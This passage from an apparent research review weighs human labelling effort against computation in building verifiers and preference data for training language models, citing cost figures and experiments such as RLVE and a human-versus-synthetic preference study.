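A grader with an answer key has a high *t*. At SWE-Gym's rate of about five minutes per task, setting up environments for 100,000 tasks would take more than 8,000 hours. A learned verifier that needs no reference answer can bring *t* close to zero, but Dockerless cannot, because every task still needs a correct patch. RLVE's hand-written graders can also bring *t* close to zero, since each environment generates as many problems as training requires. The number of tasks therefore does not distinguish learned verifiers from hand-written ones as clearly as their supporters suggest.

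The seven cases give little information about *d*, the human effort each new domain requires, because each covers one domain or a fixed mixture. JURIST's weak transfer from general preferences to code suggests that *d* is not zero. To measure it, a team would have to extend one verifier to a series of new domains and record the human hours needed to reach the same accuracy in each. If the hours fell from one domain to the next, that would be good evidence against the claim that effort simply grows.

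Showing that human work limits performance requires experiments that vary the human contribution and hold everything else steady. Skywork's comparison comes close, and human guidance helped there. But in AdvancedMathBench, extra expert annotations lowered the verifier's balanced score. For graders, the evidence comes from RLVE. With the same training set-up, policies trained on 256 environments did better on 50 unfamiliar environments than policies trained on 16, four or one. Since one environment can already generate unlimited problems, the improvement came from the variety of environments, which people had created.

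*ConsistRM* (2026) argues that dependence on labels and multi-stage pipelines already limits generative verifiers, and proposes training them on their own consistent judgements instead. Consistency takes only computation to measure, but it can mislead, as the collapse of ScalePRM's experiment with majority answers showed.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models directly on preference pairs, without a separate verifier. They estimate that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30, while a pair that models write and label costs about one cent for general helpfulness. $1,000 therefore buys 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

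At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic pairs did at least as well as human ones. But most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars, and then results levelled off or got worse. On helpfulness, 10,000 human pairs from HelpSteer3, priced at $13,000, beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarisation, human pairs never matched synthetic ones. Mixing the two sources at the $13,000 budget usually did worse than using the better source alone.

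The helpfulness results fit the idea that computation helps first and human judgement sets the limit later. But the datasets differ in who wrote the preferred answers as well as in their labels. Training begins by imitating those answers, so the quality of the writing also affects the results. A single 8-billion-parameter model wrote all the synthetic answers, and a stronger one might raise the level at which they stop helping. A language model also judged the final results, which could favour policies trained on other models' choices.

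Silver and Sutton's ceiling depends on how well experts can recognise better answers, however many hours they work. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier learned from experts' marks, yet the resulting system beat the best human score on the Putnam. The experts only needed to tell valid proofs from flawed ones, not find those proofs themselves. A ceiling is more likely in areas such as medical advice or research strategy, where even an expert may not recognise the better answer until somebody has tried it.
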